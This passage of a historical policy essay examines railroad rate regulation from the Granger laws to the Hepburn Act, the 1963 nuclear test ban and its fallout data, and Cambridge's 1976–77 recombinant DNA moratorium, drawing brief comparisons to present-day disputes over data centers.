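Railroad construction collapsed in states with and without Granger laws. In 1874 and 1875, rail networks grew faster in the Granger states than in neighboring states, and Wisconsin's, under the harshest law, grew fastest of the eight states compared. If the laws had pushed construction into neighboring states, this comparison would have overstated the damage they did, but it shows no harm.

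The comparison is too rough to rule out that the Potter Law slowed construction. The Granger states' lead over their neighbors amounts to about 280 miles of track, which a few long lines could explain. Detrick also combined 1874 and 1875, and Wisconsin's railroads may have spent 1874 finishing lines begun before the law and then built little in 1875, the year Hadley complained about. Detrick emphasized the state's 36.6 percent growth from 1873 to 1875, but about 26 percentage points of that came in 1873, before the law existed.

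The financial figures are mixed. Net earnings of Wisconsin's railroads were 30 percent higher in 1874–75 than in 1871–72, but the state's track had probably grown by about 45 percent, so earnings per mile fell. As for the missing dividends, Detrick found that railroads paid none in eighteen states in 1874 and again in eighteen states in 1875.

The Potter Law may have done little damage because it changed rates little. Mitchell's railroad charged an average of 2.50 cents to carry a ton one mile in 1873 and 2.10 cents in 1875, a fall of about 8 percent a year, but its rates had already been falling by about 6 percent a year since 1865. The panic therefore explains most of the slump. The Granger laws may have caused a small part of it, but the claim that they brought construction to a standstill is wrong.

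### From the states to Congress

The railroads also fought the Granger laws in court. The leading case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), concerned a Chicago grain elevator. Its owner argued that by limiting his prices, Illinois had taken his property without due process. The Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Munn vs Illinois* explains that Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on an old common-law rule that governments may regulate property "affected with a public interest." Under this rule, an owner who puts property to a use on which the public depends must accept some public control over it.

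The Court applied the same reasoning to railroads. The railroads lost the argument that any limit on their prices was unconstitutional, but they kept their property and the right to lobby for better terms. Waite wrote that owners who suffered from abusive laws should turn to the voters, not the courts. The ruling came too late for Wisconsin, which had given up the power the Court confirmed a year earlier.

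In 1886 the railroads won back part of what they had lost, when the Court ruled in *Wabash v. Illinois*, the case about Peoria and Gilman, that states could not regulate rates on journeys that crossed state lines. The states kept their power over local trips. The ruling had the same effect on interstate rates as pre-emption, except that no federal rules replaced the states', so nobody regulated them.

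Congress had been deadlocked over railroad regulation for a decade. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) describes short-haul shippers as stronger in the House and the railroads as stronger in the Senate. The two chambers reached a compromise within six weeks of the *Wabash* ruling. Bargaining theory suggests this was partly because the ruling left the shippers worse off without a deal, since they could no longer fall back on state laws.

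The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required "reasonable and just" rates and banned rebates and pooling, in which competing railroads shared traffic or revenue to avoid price wars. Railroads had to publish their rates, and under similar conditions could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints, but railroads still set their own prices. According to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, the commission could strike down an unjust rate but had no power to replace it. From the mid-1890s, the courts weakened the rule against charging more for shorter trips.

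Public anger over unequal rates led to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission set a maximum rate after a complaint and a hearing. In a 1907 speech, Theodore Roosevelt said the act also gave the commission "absolute control over the accounts of railways" (quoted in dwkcommentaries, *President Theodore Roosevelt’s “Decoration Day” Speech About the Railroads (May 30, 1907)*). The railroads could still propose their own rates and challenge the commission in court. They could also raise rates without waiting for approval until 1910, when the Mann-Elkins Act let the commission suspend increases while it investigated them.

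### What happened to the network

The approximate totals up to 1910 in the next table come from the annual additions in FRED's *Increases in Railroad Mileage for United States*. The 1916 figure, the network's peak, comes from the Commerce Yearbook's *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*.

| Year | Miles of railroad | Average miles added per year since the previous row | Average yearly growth |
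|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 53,000 | – | – |
| 1880 | 93,000 | 4,000 | 5.8% |
| 1890 | 167,000 | 7,300 | 6.0% |
| 1900 | 194,000 | 2,800 | 1.5% |
| 1910 | 240,000 | 4,600 | 2.2% |
| 1916 | 254,000 | 2,300 | 0.9% |

Growth slowed sharply after the Interstate Commerce Act. Railroads added 12,876 miles in 1887, more than in any other year, and only 6,900 in 1888. But construction had also fallen from 11,569 miles in 1882 to 2,975 in 1885, before there was any federal regulation. Railroad building went through booms and slumps, and the act came at the peak of a boom. There were also fewer places left to connect. By 1899, Cain writes, every major city was on the national network.

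The figures are just as hard to interpret after the Hepburn Act. Railroads added about 4,800 miles a year from 1901 to 1907 and 3,900 a year from 1908 to 1911. Stricter regulation could have caused the drop, but so could the financial panic of 1907 or the shortage of good routes.

Mileage also becomes a poorer measure of growth as a network fills in, because a railroad can expand by adding cars or a second track instead of a new route. According to the Commerce Yearbook, freight traffic rose by about 28 percent between 1907 and 1913, while mileage rose by only 9 percent. These figures do not show whether the railroads were investing enough to keep up with the traffic.

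### Who gained from regulation

Historians disagree about whether regulation restrained the railroads or served them. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads wanted federal regulation because their own price-fixing agreements kept collapsing. Some executives did support it. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era* quotes Chauncey Depew, attorney for the New York Central, who came to believe that regulation was necessary "for the protection of both the public and the railroads." But such support is weak evidence of what the whole industry wanted, and the 1887 act banned pooling, which railroads had used to prevent price wars.

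Gilligan and colleagues found a way that the short-haul rule could have benefited both the railroads and some of their critics. Suppose a railroad charges $30 a carload from a small town, where it has a monopoly, and $20 between two cities, where it has competitors. The rule forbids the higher charge for the shorter trip. If the railroad sets both rates at $25, the town's shippers save $5 a carload and the cities' shippers pay $5 more. With 60 short-haul loads and 100 long-haul loads, its revenue rises from $3,800 to $4,000 if it loses no traffic.

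Competition would normally push the long-haul rate back down. But under the rule, a railroad that cuts its long-haul rate must also cut what it charges small towns, which makes price cuts more expensive. Each railroad therefore has less reason to undercut the others, even without an agreement.

To test this, Gilligan and colleagues measured how monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888 moved around the *Wabash* ruling, and again when the new commission began to interpret the short-haul rule, after allowing for movements in the overall market. Across the two events, shares in coal companies, which shipped heavily over short distances, rose by 15.8 percent. Shares in all five groups of railroads also rose, by between 2.3 and 13.1 percent. Railroads gained more where they earned high returns, which the researchers took as a sign of local monopoly. Railroads did not gain more where price agreements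 had been failing, although Kolko's theory suggests they would have.

These results support the idea of a compromise that helped both sides, but they are not conclusive. *Wabash* both freed railroads from state limits and made a federal law more likely, so investors may have been welcoming the end of state limits rather than the prospect of federal regulation. The comparison among railroads also uses only five groups of shares.

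Albro Martin argues in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the harm came later, when the Hepburn and Mann-Elkins acts let the commission hold rates down until the railroads could no longer attract enough investment. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), which is sympathetic to Martin, connects this to decades of car shortages, worn track and poor earnings. The mechanism is plausible because a fixed price leaves less money for investment as costs rise. A railroad with $100 of revenue and $70 of costs has $30 left for investors and new equipment. If costs rise by 20 percent and the commission refuses any rate increase, only $16 remains.

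Mullin's *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (2000) found evidence for part of Martin's argument. From 1910 to 1917 the commission repeatedly refused rate increases although the railroads' costs were rising, and several of these decisions caused railroad shares to fall. Shares rose sharply when the government took over the railroads in 1917. Mullin concludes that the earlier regulation had hurt the companies. But the compensation the government promised may also have raised share prices, and a fall in share prices does not measure how much less the railroads built. The evidence is stronger against Kolko's view of this period than for Martin's claim about investment.

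Gilligan and Mullin can both be right, because regulation changed over time. The 1887 act left pricing largely to the railroads and may have reduced competition between them. After 1906 the commission could hold prices down while costs rose. If rate regulation slowed the railroads, it probably did so then, when the network was already close to its greatest length.

Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that promoters of the transcontinental lines used political influence and investors' enthusiasm to build far ahead of demand, enriching themselves while their companies failed. In his view, the country could have had railroads without building so many so soon. If so, a law that delayed some lines might have saved money and spared some of the people in their path. But the rate laws did not single out wasteful projects, and a low maximum rate could also stop a line that a town badly needed.

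Regulation may also have changed what the railroads did for the economy. Maggor (2024) argues in *Escaping the Periphery* that rate limits were a form of industrial policy that helped manufacturing grow in the West, instead of leaving the region to export raw materials. If so, the limits' most important effect was on the kind of economic growth, which mileage totals don't measure.

### The comparison with data centers

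Zweifel-Keegan sees White's account as a warning about building AI infrastructure too fast, but prefers a different precedent for local resistance, the opposition to high-voltage power lines that crossed Minnesota farms in the 1970s. The lines burdened farmers and brought them no particular benefit. When hearings and legal complaints failed, some farmers toppled transmission towers, which delayed the lines for years.

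Most of the Grangers were railroad customers. They wanted trains to keep running and to carry their grain for less, so a rate limit could give them much of what they wanted. A family living beside a data center may never knowingly use it, and cheaper computing would not make up for the noise. The rate laws are more like current rules on data centers' electricity costs, which also deal with how a company divides the cost of a shared network among its customers.

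## The 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground

The nuclear arms race involved two close rivals, whereas no foreign country was about to overtake the American railroads. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and each government feared it could lose a war if it fell behind. Both used test explosions to find out whether new designs worked. In 1963 they nevertheless agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They went on testing underground for almost thirty years.

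### Fallout

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces radioactive debris, which is called *fallout* when it comes back down. Some of it lands near the test site within hours. Powerful bombs also push debris into the stratosphere. The United Nations committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimates in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that debris stays in the lower stratosphere for three months to two years on average. Most of it then falls with rain, often on countries that had nothing to do with the test.

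On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its yield, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, is the largest of any American test listed in Norris and Cochran's *United States Nuclear Tests* (1994). The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited atolls, and American forces evacuated more than 200 islanders. Ash also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, but American officials blamed hepatitis. By the summer of 1955, more than 30 million people in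 Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

Farther from the test sites, the main worry was strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity and behaves like calcium in the body. Rain carries it onto grass, cows eat the grass, and the strontium ends up in the bones and teeth of children who drink the milk. About half of the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other St. Louis residents.

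The group began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. The crown of a baby tooth takes in most of its calcium between mid-pregnancy and the child's first birthday, so a tooth that falls out at age seven shows roughly how much strontium-90 was in the family's food when the child was born. Volunteers took forms to schools, libraries and drugstores. Dentists, churches and scout groups helped collect the teeth, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the project. The federal Public Health Service paid for a laboratory with an initial grant of $197,454. Staff crushed the teeth and measured their radiation with a counter shielded by steel from a First World War battleship (Missouri Encyclopedia). Alvarez and Mangano (2022) put the number of teeth collected at 320,000.

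The survey's best-known result could not have influenced the treaty. It found that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, but the children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The results the group published in *Science* in 1961 covered children born in the early 1950s and showed a smaller rise. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's findings to the Senate when he testified for the treaty.

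The tooth survey measured children's exposure to fallout, not whether it made them ill. The CDC, the American public health agency, estimates that fallout from distant tests gave the average American a total dose of about 0.7 millisieverts, equal to two or three years of natural radiation from outside the body. Even a small added cancer risk could cause many deaths across a whole population, but nobody could have identified which deaths the fallout caused. The survey showed parents that fallout from explosions thousands of miles away had reached their children.

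### The moratorium and the dispute over inspections

The first attempt to stop testing was an informal moratorium. On October 31, 1958, the United States suspended its tests on the understanding that the Soviet Union would do the same, and Britain joined them. The moratorium had no treaty, inspectors or penalty for leaving. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and soon exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. President Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet restart and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

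This pause largely delayed tests that the United States and the Soviet Union later made up. They carried out 48 tests in 1957 and averaged 71 a year from 1958 to 1962, even though they tested nothing for almost three of those years. Both rushed to finish tests before the moratorium and tested heavily once it ended.

Cheating on a permanent ban on all tests would have been hard to detect, because an underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle the shaking by setting off its bomb in a large cavity, which is known as *decoupling*. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which the Soviet government regarded as spying. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections, as the Arms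 Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. He offered two or three a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten, then for seven. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer, a constraint of the kind Putnam's two-level game describes.

The governments avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without entering its territory, for example by collecting radioactive dust from the air, so a ban on these tests needed no inspectors. Kennedy called for new talks in June 1963, and his envoy Averell Harriman reached an agreement in Moscow the next month. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. Its preamble still stated the goal of ending all tests, which many of the protesters also wanted.

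### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards

Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators wanted to know what the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, thought of the treaty. The chiefs had no formal veto, but their opposition might have defeated it. They agreed to support it if the government adopted four safeguards:

1. a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing program of underground tests;
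2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
3. the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly;
4. better ways to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The first safeguard assured the chiefs that weapons development would continue. The second and third responded to problems from the moratorium. The laboratories had struggled to keep their staff, and after the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States had needed seven months to begin its own atmospheric tests. The fourth safeguard addressed the fear of secret tests.

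Even with these promises, the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, testified that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. Kennedy accepted the safeguards in writing, and on September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. To win the military's consent, he had promised to fund more underground testing. This suited the chiefs because they could learn most of what they needed to know about new warheads from underground tests.

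### Tests and fallout before and after

The next table shows how testing changed. The test counts come from *Nuclear Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, a compilation by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI that draws on official lists from both governments. The yearly totals match the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and the official Russian list that the Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces. The last column gives UNSCEAR's figures for worldwide strontium-90 fallout in petabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity.

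| Year | US, atmosphere | US, underground | USSR, atmosphere | USSR, underground | Strontium-90 fallout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 | 32.7 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.8 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.9 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 | 19.4 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 | 63.2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 108 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 | 76.9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 | 41.8 |
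| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 | 19.8 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 | 10.3 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 | 11.0 |

The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests. The four American entries for 1963 are surface experiments conducted with Britain before the treaty.

Fallout peaked in 1963, a year after the heaviest testing, because debris from the 1961 and 1962 tests was still coming down. By 1967 it had dropped by about 90 percent. UNSCEAR estimates that the average person's yearly dose from atmospheric tests fell from 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 to less than 0.006 in the 1990s.

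Both countries had stopped large atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, so the treaty did not start this decline. Fallout had also dropped by almost two-thirds between 1959 and 1960, during the moratorium. But the heaviest atmospheric testing in history followed that moratorium, whereas neither country has openly tested in the atmosphere since the treaty. The treaty probably helped mainly by making an existing pause last.

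The United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons at least as often after the treaty as they had before the moratorium. From 1954 to 1958, the United States conducted 151 tests and the Soviet Union 75. From 1964 to 1968, the United States conducted 229, about 50% more, and the Soviet Union again conducted 75. The two countries' combined total did fall from 175 tests in 1962 to 54 in 1964, but that comparison is misleading because 1962 was exceptional. Norris and Cochran attribute the high American total that year to the expectation of a ban.

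The number of tests is only a rough measure of progress in weapons, but other evidence also suggests that the treaty did not slow it. The US stockpile grew from about 28,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to a peak of just over 31,000 in 1967. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986. In 1970 the United States deployed its first missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets, using a warhead developed after the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano, who credit the tooth survey with helping to win ratification, conclude that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup.

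The treaty did restrict some kinds of testing. Nobody could set off a 50-megaton bomb underground, and the armed forces could no longer study how a high-altitude explosion affects missiles and radar. *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*, a table from the website Atomic Archive, puts the combined force of Soviet tests at about 230 megatons in 1961–65 and less than 7 in 1966–70. The treaty was not the only cause of the fall, because more accurate missiles also reduced the need for such large bombs.

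The treaty was also an obstacle to Plowshare, an American program to use nuclear explosions for civilian work such as digging canals. An explosion that digs a canal throws debris into the air, and some could cross a border. The Department of Energy attributes the program's end in 1975 to economic and environmental concerns. In the terms used for the other cases, the treaty put a ceiling on certain activities and changed the form of the rest without lowering the overall pace.

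Underground testing still caused some harm. Explosions sometimes *vented*, or leaked radioactive gas and dust to the surface. Debris from a Soviet test in 1965 reached Japan, and a leak from the Baneberry test in Nevada in 1970 spread beyond the test site. Neither country stopped testing because of these leaks. The people at greatest risk now lived near a few permanent sites, mainly in Nevada and Kazakhstan. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, governments have put most of the world's test sites on the lands of indigenous peoples, far from their own capitals.

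### France and China

France and China refused to sign. France was starting to build its own arsenal, and China had not yet tested a bomb. SIPRI counts 46 French atmospheric tests after 1963, the last in 1974, and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980. UNSCEAR finds that Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 fallout in the northern hemisphere from 1968 to 1988. Total fallout still stayed far below its 1963 peak, because France and China tested much less than the superpowers had.

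France eventually moved underground too. Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. The court then closed the case without deciding whether the tests were legal. France went on testing underground in the Pacific until 1996.

The superpowers kept the limit even though these two countries ignored it. This fits the prediction that governments will accept limits if an agreement binds their closest rivals and their other rivals are far behind. But it is an easy test, since the superpowers gave up little by keeping the limit.

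### Why the governments agreed

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that protest pushed governments into the treaty. The American group SANE had campaigned against testing since 1957. Its co-founder, Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the agreement and urged Kennedy to give a speech about peace. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later gave much of the credit to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling, who had organized a petition signed by thousands of scientists.

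The treaty banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, which supports Wittner. But atmospheric tests were also the easiest to detect from abroad, so the dispute over inspections would have led to the same ban. The treaty's terms alone cannot show whether the negotiators cared more about fallout or about verification. Protest also explains American policy better than Soviet policy, because Soviet citizens could not campaign freely against their government, although Khrushchev did care about opinion abroad.

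The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war, helps explain the treaty's timing. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered a ban on atmospheric tests only, and Khrushchev had refused. Public concern about fallout was already strong then, and the United States already knew how to test underground. By July 1963, the crisis had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to reduce tension. But the crisis was not the only change. The Soviet Union had also finished a huge series of atmospheric tests and fallen out with China.

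Kennedy also pressed for a test ban because he feared that nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 he warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. A ban would make it harder for a new country to develop a bomb, because underground tests require more skill and money than atmospheric ones. The treaty did not stop China, which exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

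The option of testing underground mattered most for military consent. The United States conducted its first fully contained underground test, Rainier, in 1957, and Norris and Cochran count 116 US underground tests before the treaty. The Soviet Union had conducted only two. It tested nothing from late December 1962 until March 1964, partly to prepare for large-scale underground testing, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. But having an alternative did not by itself lead either country to stop testing in the atmosphere, where they conducted 117 tests between them in 1962.

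Public pressure gave the governments a reason to stop atmospheric tests, and underground testing let them do so without giving up much. The available evidence does not show whether Kennedy would have sought the treaty without the protests. The evidence is clearer that he could not have won over the Joint Chiefs without underground testing. After the treaty took effect, fallout and public interest in testing both declined, which left less pressure for a complete ban.

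### From the 1996 treaty to 2026

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They stopped testing entirely only as the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American testing, and the last American test took place that September. Britain, which relied on the Nevada site, had to stop as well. France and China conducted further tests before joining the others in 1996 in signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

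President Clinton used a method like Kennedy's to win military support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He promised to fund research that would keep the weapons reliable without explosions, to maintain the ability to resume testing, and to consider leaving the treaty if a vital weapon could no longer be certified as safe and reliable. The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. It has not taken effect because it lacks ratification from nine required countries, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The norm against testing has largely held anyway. Since 1998, only North Korea has openly conducted nuclear tests, most recently in 2017.

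In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found the order hard to interpret, because the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests and already conducts many without a nuclear explosion. Trump might also have meant missile tests. Later statements from the vice president and the secretary of defense did not settle the question.

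Experts interviewed for Defense News (Losey, 2025) opposed a return to explosive testing because other countries would follow and could use their own tests to catch up. The United States has conducted about half of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests, so it has more data than any rival. A test ban helps preserve that lead, so the United States has a military reason to keep the ban.

Detecting secret nuclear tests has remained a problem since the Cold War. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test like those China allegedly conducts in secret (Trevithick, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear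 sites.

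## Genetic engineering research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1982

In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), paused the riskiest genetic engineering experiments for seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The city then let most of them go ahead on terms stricter than the federal government's. When the pause began, nobody had shown that such work had ever made anyone ill, whereas fallout had already reached children's teeth by the time the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

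### What the scientists feared

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, described the method for Harvard's student newspaper. Enzymes cut DNA at particular points, leaving "sticky" ends to which researchers can attach a gene from another species. Researchers put the gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. If the bacterium can also read the gene, it makes the corresponding protein, such as insulin for people with diabetes.

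The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack feared a disaster if an agent that scientists were handling turned out to cause cancer in people. An engineered microbe that escaped could multiply, so a small accident might grow into a larger one.

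In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off some of the more hazardous experiments. About 150 scientists met the next February at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for much of the research, issued those rules on June 23, 1976. Each experiment was assigned one of four levels of physical containment according to its risk. P1 required little more than careful laboratory practice. P4, for the most dangerous work, required researchers to change all their clothes and shower on the way in and out. The NIH also ranked the host microbes. An EK2 host, for example, was a weakened *E. coli* that would rarely survive outside a laboratory.

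The rules applied only to scientists with federal grants. A company that paid for its own research could ignore them.

### The mayor's hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level, in an old biology building with an insect problem. Its notice of a public meeting, placed in a newspaper's classified advertisements, mentioned tumors and viruses but not recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the plan first divided Harvard's biologists. One said he would move his office if the university built the laboratory. Opponents invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to an internal review, and in June 1976 a weekly paper ran the story on its cover as "Biohazards at Harvard."

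Mayor Alfred Vellucci saw the article after a secretary noticed it. He had fought the universities for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He also represented East Cambridge, where people lived beside factories, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. At the hearings, Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. He asked the dean of Harvard's public health school, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean admitted he would sympathize with the mayor.

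Participants at Asilomar had left the danger to scientists and the agencies that funded them, but Vellucci treated it as a matter of public health in a crowded city. This gave him a legal argument, because Massachusetts towns had long had broad powers to prevent "causes of sickness." The council could therefore try to stop the research as well as refuse a building permit.

On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but *Current Opinion*, an account by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, limits it to P3 and P4 experiments. The narrower version is more likely, since the city told its review board to study P3 research. In September the council unanimously added three months. Vellucci asked for another 90 days in January 1977, and the council granted 30. The council wanted time to study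 the risks, which is also the usual reason for data center moratoriums.

### A jury of residents

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted scientists. Sullivan replied, in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), that scientists had started the dispute and that nearly all of those who understood it had already taken a side.

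He instead appointed residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a nun who worked at a hospital, a neighborhood organizer and two former councilors. One of the former councilors, Daniel Hayes, a businessman who had also been mayor, became chairman. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy, also served.

The board could hire consultants, examine laboratory plans and demand reports from the universities' safety committees. It met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. Scientists had to persuade them that the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt." No new technology could literally meet that standard,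 but in practice the board asked for extra protection where it still had doubts.

Its unanimous report, delivered on January 5, 1977, recommended allowing P3 research. The council turned the recommendations into law on February 7. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required researchers to follow the NIH guidelines and added conditions of its own:

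- every P3 experiment had to use an EK2 host or a safer one;
- laboratories had to check the purity of their bacteria and test whether the engineered ones resisted common antibiotics;
- universities had to look for escaped organisms in their workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses;
- each university's safety committee needed a member from the community with no ties to the institution;
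- nobody could conduct experiments that called for more than P3 and EK2.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review research proposals and inspect laboratories. A violation cost $200 a day, a trivial sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

The universities could meet most of these conditions, unlike some that governments later set for nuclear plants. Hayes thought the EK2 rule added a safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher." In *DNA, Eventually*, the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, told Dalton that the combination would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. But the terms stopped some work. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed.

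Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councilors in voting for the ordinance. He filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed the research. Ackermann, who had guided the ordinance through the council, said the city could not stop the work. At the meeting, covered in Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, she said that if scientists couldn't do it in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont," a nearby suburb.

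### How much research stopped

The moratorium lasted seven months on paper, but it affected different laboratories differently.

| Work in Cambridge | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 experiments | Continued, if the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 | none |
| P3 experiments at MIT | Stopped until February 1977 | up to 7 months |
| P3 experiments at Harvard | Had no laboratory of their own until October 1978 | unclear |
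| P4 experiments | Not permitted under the ordinance | indefinite |

Some P3 laboratories at MIT were ready in January 1977 and had to wait. Harvard had no laboratory ready for such work, so it could not have started even without the moratorium. A dean said that January that Harvard's laboratory would open in May or June, but researchers did not start work there until October 31, 1978, about 17 months later than he expected. The Biohazards Committee had approved the safety precautions only that October. The delay was more than twice as long as the moratorium, but it is unclear how much of it came from construction and how much from the city's review.

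David Baltimore predicted in December 1976 that top researchers would leave. The chairman of Harvard's biology department disagreed, and McGinn (1976), in *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban*, found only one Harvard researcher whom the moratorium had directly affected: Tom Maniatis, a new assistant professor who wanted to copy mammalian genes. Maniatis had gone to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where he and four others produced the first full-length copy of a mammalian gene's messenger RNA. Harvard MCB's *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his later department, says he decided to move to Caltech after reading that Cambridge had extended its moratorium. He returned to Harvard in 1981.

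Cambridge lost Maniatis for about five years, but American science probably lost little. Maniatis thought the move had helped him, since as a new professor at Harvard he would have had to teach and sit on committees. But his is only one case, and a successful one. *From scientific exile to gene editing pioneer*, an episode of the podcast *Short Wave*, describes how the ban also drove out Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young biologist who later helped get bacteria to make insulin. Researchers who gave up a project instead of moving it would be harder to trace.

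Harvard scientists gave a less favorable account. In spring 1977 a University of California team made a discovery that workers in one Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued themselves. Chira, in *Red Tape and DNA*, cites this as an example of Harvard falling behind. That may be right, but the claim came from the scientists who missed the discovery, and their group had no P3 laboratory of its own, so it would have needed to borrow one even if the council had never acted.

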